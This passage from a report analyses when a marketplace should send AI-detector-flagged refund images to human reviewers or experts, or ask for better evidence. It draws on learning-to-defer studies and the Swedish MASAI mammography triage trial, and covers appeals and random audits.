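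That version treats all errors as equally bad and the person's time as free. With costs included, an image should go to a reviewer when the expected fall in the cost of errors exceeds the price of the reviewer's time. Let q be the probability that the image is fake, given the detector's score. Paying a fraudulent claim costs M, refusing an honest one costs F, and a review costs t. The reviewer's hit rate is h and false alarm rate is f. If the marketplace would otherwise accept the claim, a review is worthwhile when

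q × h × M − (1 − q) × f × F > t

The first term is the fraud that the reviewer prevents, and the second is the harm from honest claims that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Suppose a fraudulent refund costs $200, a wrongful refusal costs $100 and a review costs $2. With the marketplace's reviewers, a review is worthwhile only if q is above about 15 per cent when the marketplace would otherwise approve the claim, or below about 58 per cent when it would otherwise refuse. Reviewers should therefore see images with q between 15 and 58 per cent, and the marketplace should decide the rest without them.

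When 1 per cent of images are fake, the average flagged image has a 42 per cent chance of being fake, which is within the range where review is worthwhile. When 0.1 per cent are fake, the chance is only 7 per cent, and reviewing the average flag costs more than it saves, mainly because reviewers would refuse too many honest claims. If reviewers instead respond to suspicion by requesting better evidence, and that request costs $5 and settles the question, review becomes worthwhile when the chance of a fake is about 2 per cent.

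Reviewers' time also becomes more valuable as the queue grows, because each review delays later cases. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, count this delay against each review. The best rule then depends on the backlog, so a case that deserves a review on a quiet morning may not deserve one during a rush. Lykouris and Weng criticise the common practice of using fixed upper and lower thresholds because these ignore the backlog, which can overload reviewers at busy times and leave them idle at quiet ones.

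Capacity differs between reviewers as well. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, divided financial fraud alerts among nine analysts, each with their own workload limit. Their method estimated each analyst's chance of being right on each alert and searched for the assignment with the lowest overall cost of errors. It reduced that cost by an average of 8.4 per cent compared with other methods.

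The analysts in that test were simulated. Mou and colleagues also simulated their experts, but modelled some on real people whose accuracy declined during a session. They cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A similar decline among the marketplace's reviewers would raise the number of false flags they confirm from about 171 to 280 a day. Mou and colleagues' system tracks each expert's recent record and sends fewer cases to those doing badly. It needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, but a fraud team often never finds out.

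### Does it work to ask people only when the detector is unsure?

*Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection* (Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on faces that the researchers had retouched, swapped or morphed. In two tests, 787 people compared each suspect photo with a trusted photo of the same person. People were right about 65 per cent of the time and the software 75 per cent. The researchers then averaged the human and software scores, but only for the roughly 20 per cent of images on which the software was unsure. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent in one test and 80 per cent in the other.

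The gain is less impressive than it looks. The researchers consulted people only about images that the software had weakly flagged as manipulated, so people could cancel a flag but could never catch a fake that the software had passed. The published figures imply these error rates:

| Test | Software alone: hits / false alarms | With people on unsure cases | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the images manipulated | 90% / 40% | 83% / 25% | 1.5 → 1.6 |
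| A quarter manipulated | 73% / 24% | 71% / 17% | 1.3 → 1.5 |

Most of the improvement came from flagging fewer images. The software ran at its default threshold of 0.5, and a higher threshold might have achieved much of the same gain without human review. Ibsen and colleagues did not look for the best thresholds or establish whether people would defer to the software if they saw its verdict.

The EINSTEIN Consortium recommends the approach because a highly confident algorithm "can be trusted". For synthetic images, this is the weakest part of the argument. Yang and colleagues suggest that detectors learn to detect the flaws of familiar generators and classify images without those flaws as real. A fake from a new generator can therefore get a confident "real" score and never reach a human reviewer. Detectors can also label real material as fake with equal confidence, as Pehlivanoglu and colleagues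 found with videos.

Recalibration helps when the scores have only shifted. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports a milder case, in which a recalibrated detector lost between two and eight points on an unfamiliar family of generators. Yang and colleagues can estimate their correction even from unlabelled images, but they assume that the scores of all the new fakes shift by about the same amount, which may not be true of a queue with images from a dozen generators.

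A detector can also fail to produce a score, for example because a file is damaged or in an unusual format. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) warns that software often records such a failure as a score of zero, which counts as a confident "real". Missing scores can also cause the opposite error. When four of the five detectors in that paper's system returned nothing and the fifth returned "real", the system gave a 99.85 per cent probability that the image was AI-generated. An operator should treat a missing score as a separate outcome and send the image to a person, or ask the customer to upload it again. Otherwise, a claimant who discovers which files break the detector can reliably get past it.

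### When to call an expert, and when to ask for better evidence

Domain experts were only modestly better than other people at spotting synthetic images, except where their skill closely matched the task. They are most worth consulting when the claim is large, the doubt is about what the picture shows, and they have something to compare it with, such as a patient's earlier X-rays. If the doubt is about the file, for example because it shows signs of editing or has a strange history, a forensic specialist is the better choice.

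Suppose an expert charges $50 and, with earlier records to consult, catches 95 per cent of fakes with 2 per cent false alarms. By the review formula, paying the expert to check a $200 claim is better than no review only if the chance of a fake is between about 27 and 44 per cent. For a $5,000 claim, if a wrongful refusal also costs 25 times as much, the range widens to between 2 and 89 per cent. An expert who had only the picture, and was no more accurate than the marketplace's own reviewers, would not be worth $50 on the $200 claim, whatever the chance of a fake.

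Obtaining better evidence often improves a decision more than finding a better judge. The EINSTEIN project's *The Morphing Attack* calls comparison with a trusted live photo "far more powerful" than examining a single passport picture, and Godage and colleagues' results for people also support this. The value of a new picture depends on how the claimant makes it. A second uploaded photograph proves little, since someone who generated the first can generate another. Uploaded video can also be faked, as the crab buyer's was. A live video call is harder to fake, particularly if the reviewer asks the customer to turn the object over or put something next to it.

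An app that takes the picture and sends it straight to the marketplace makes it harder to substitute another image. Ngan and Grother rank such unattended capture below a photograph taken in front of staff. A fraudster can still point the camera at a tablet showing a fake, or feed a false image into the app, so the app needs defences against both. Ngan and Grother recommend that photo booths and similar equipment encrypt the picture and prevent uploads.

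Content Credentials are the easiest evidence to check when they exist, and a record that names an AI generator can quickly settle whether a picture is AI-generated. A missing record should lead at most to a request for a live picture. Even a perfect record shows only how a picture originated, so a photo of a broken cup, for example, may show somebody else's cup.

If goods can be sent back, the marketplace can inspect them instead of judging the image. If a return and inspection cost $15 and reliably reveal the truth about a $200 claim, they pay for themselves when the chance of fraud exceeds 7.5 per cent. The marketplace should then ask for returns on the average flagged claim when 1 per cent of images are fake, but not when 0.1 per cent are. Returns are useless for crabs or rotten fruit, so the marketplace would have to rely on the seller's packing footage or a prompt video call.

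### A tested case: breast screening in Sweden

No published trial has tested any of these arrangements on synthetic evidence in a working queue. The nearest well-tested case is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Like the marketplace, a screening programme checks many images to find a few targets. About 0.8 per cent of the women in the AI group had a cancer that was found at screening or in the following two years.

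*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the triage trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only at the end of their own reading. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

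| Result | With AI triage | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The software labelled about 1 per cent of mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39 per cent of them.

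*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the last two years of follow-up, which covered cancers that appeared after a clear screening. There were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial aimed to show that AI triage was not more than 20 per cent worse, and it succeeded. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

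The Swedish MASAI trial supports giving risky cases more attention. It did not test accepting the others unseen, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated the effect of leaving low-scoring mammograms unread, using past mammograms from a sample with extra cancers. Skipping those with a score of 5 or less would have removed 54 per cent of the reading and missed 1.6 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found. Almost a quarter of the cancers that emerged between screenings also had such low scores, so the software would not have flagged them. A platform that accepts everything its detector passes is closer to the Norwegian scenario than to MASAI.

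The trial also tested triage, scores and marks together, and each could have contributed to the result. Radiologists knew the score before they began, which Hernström and colleagues intended to make them more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on the rest. Other trials combined AI and radiologists differently. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist was suspicious. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across three such trials but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions.

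MASAI had some advantages that fraud review lacks. Its software came from one company and read images from one type of machine, while a marketplace receives screenshots, compressed files and photos from hundreds of phone models. Most of its 16 radiologists had years of experience in breast screening. Tumours do not change to evade the software, as fraudulent images can, and a woman recalled by mistake has another examination rather than facing an accusation. Most importantly, the researchers could check the results against tissue samples and a cancer registry, and missed tumours are usually found later, whereas a successful fake refund claim may never be discovered.

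### Wrongful refusals and appeals

If the marketplace refused every claim that both the detector and a reviewer judged fake, it would refuse 248 honest customers a day, or about 90,000 a year. The number would be much higher if the detector and reviewer tended to make mistakes on the same images. Even when they correctly flag an image, the customer may be honest and may only have sharpened a picture of real damage. A flag therefore justifies asking about the claim, but an accusation of fraud needs evidence from outside the picture, such as a duplicate image, contradictory videos or a returned item in perfect condition.

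An appeal should be able to change the outcome, but a second reviewer who sees the same compressed picture and the first verdict will often repeat the first mistake. The marketplace can make a correction more likely by keeping the uploaded file unaltered, telling the customer what looked wrong, accepting new evidence, and giving the case to someone who has not seen the detector's score. Sellers such as the one with the cut-up garment also need a way to have a person decide their case.

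Appeals are a poor measure of error. Suppose half of the 248 honest customers who were refused appeal, along with a tenth of the 540 refused fraudsters. Honest customers then make up 70 per cent of those who appeal, although only 31 per cent of the refusals were wrong. Appeals also leave out customers who find the process too troublesome, and nobody appeals against a fraudulent claim that the marketplace paid. Adjusting the detector using appeals alone would gradually make it more lenient.

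### Checking the images that nobody flagged

The marketplace learns almost nothing about the images it accepts, because it doesn't investigate them. Saketos and colleagues explain that if a few early results make the detector look reliable on some type of image, the system can stop sending that type for review and so never collect the evidence that would correct it. Their solution is to assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the results where there are few of them, which sends more cases to people. Lykouris and Weng instead reserve some review capacity for cases whose labels would improve later decisions, with at most one such case waiting at a time.

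Both methods assume that the human reviewer is always right. This assumption is badly wrong for synthetic images, and a detector retrained on reviewers' verdicts would learn their mistakes.

A random audit can give better answers if it uses stronger evidence than the image, such as the returned item. In the detector-first arrangement, the 98,290 images that the detector passes each day include 280 fakes, or about one in 350. If the marketplace randomly chose 350 of these claims a day and had the items returned, it would find about one fake a day, or 30 a month. A month's results would put the number of missed fakes between roughly 190 and 400 a day, and the detector's hit rate between 64 and 79 per cent. At $15 per return, the audit would cost $5,250 a day, compared with $56,000 a day in missed fraud at $200 a claim.

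Ordinary reviewers could not do this job by eye. Over the month they would identify about 22 of the 30 fakes, but also call some 2,600 real photographs fake. Planted fakes would not solve this either, because they measure how well reviewers perform, not how many fakes claimants are sending.

The audit has to include claims that look safe. If the marketplace checked only new accounts and expensive goods, fraudsters could move to cheap goods and old accounts, and its figures would wrongly show that fraud was falling.

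New generators create a similar illusion. Suppose half the fraudsters switch to one whose images the detector catches only 20 per cent of the time. Flags fall from 1,710 to 1,450 a day, which a manager might welcome, while missed fakes nearly double to 540 a day. The monthly audit would find about 58 fakes instead of 30, which is a clear warning but comes weeks late. In a single week, the rise from about 7 to 13 could easily be chance.

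A faster test is to make fakes with each new generator as it appears, upload them through the marketplace's own system so that they are compressed as usual, and count how many the detector flags. The operator can then adjust the threshold or retrain the detector. Until then, the marketplace could ask for live pictures more often in the categories where the detector most often misses the new generator's fakes.
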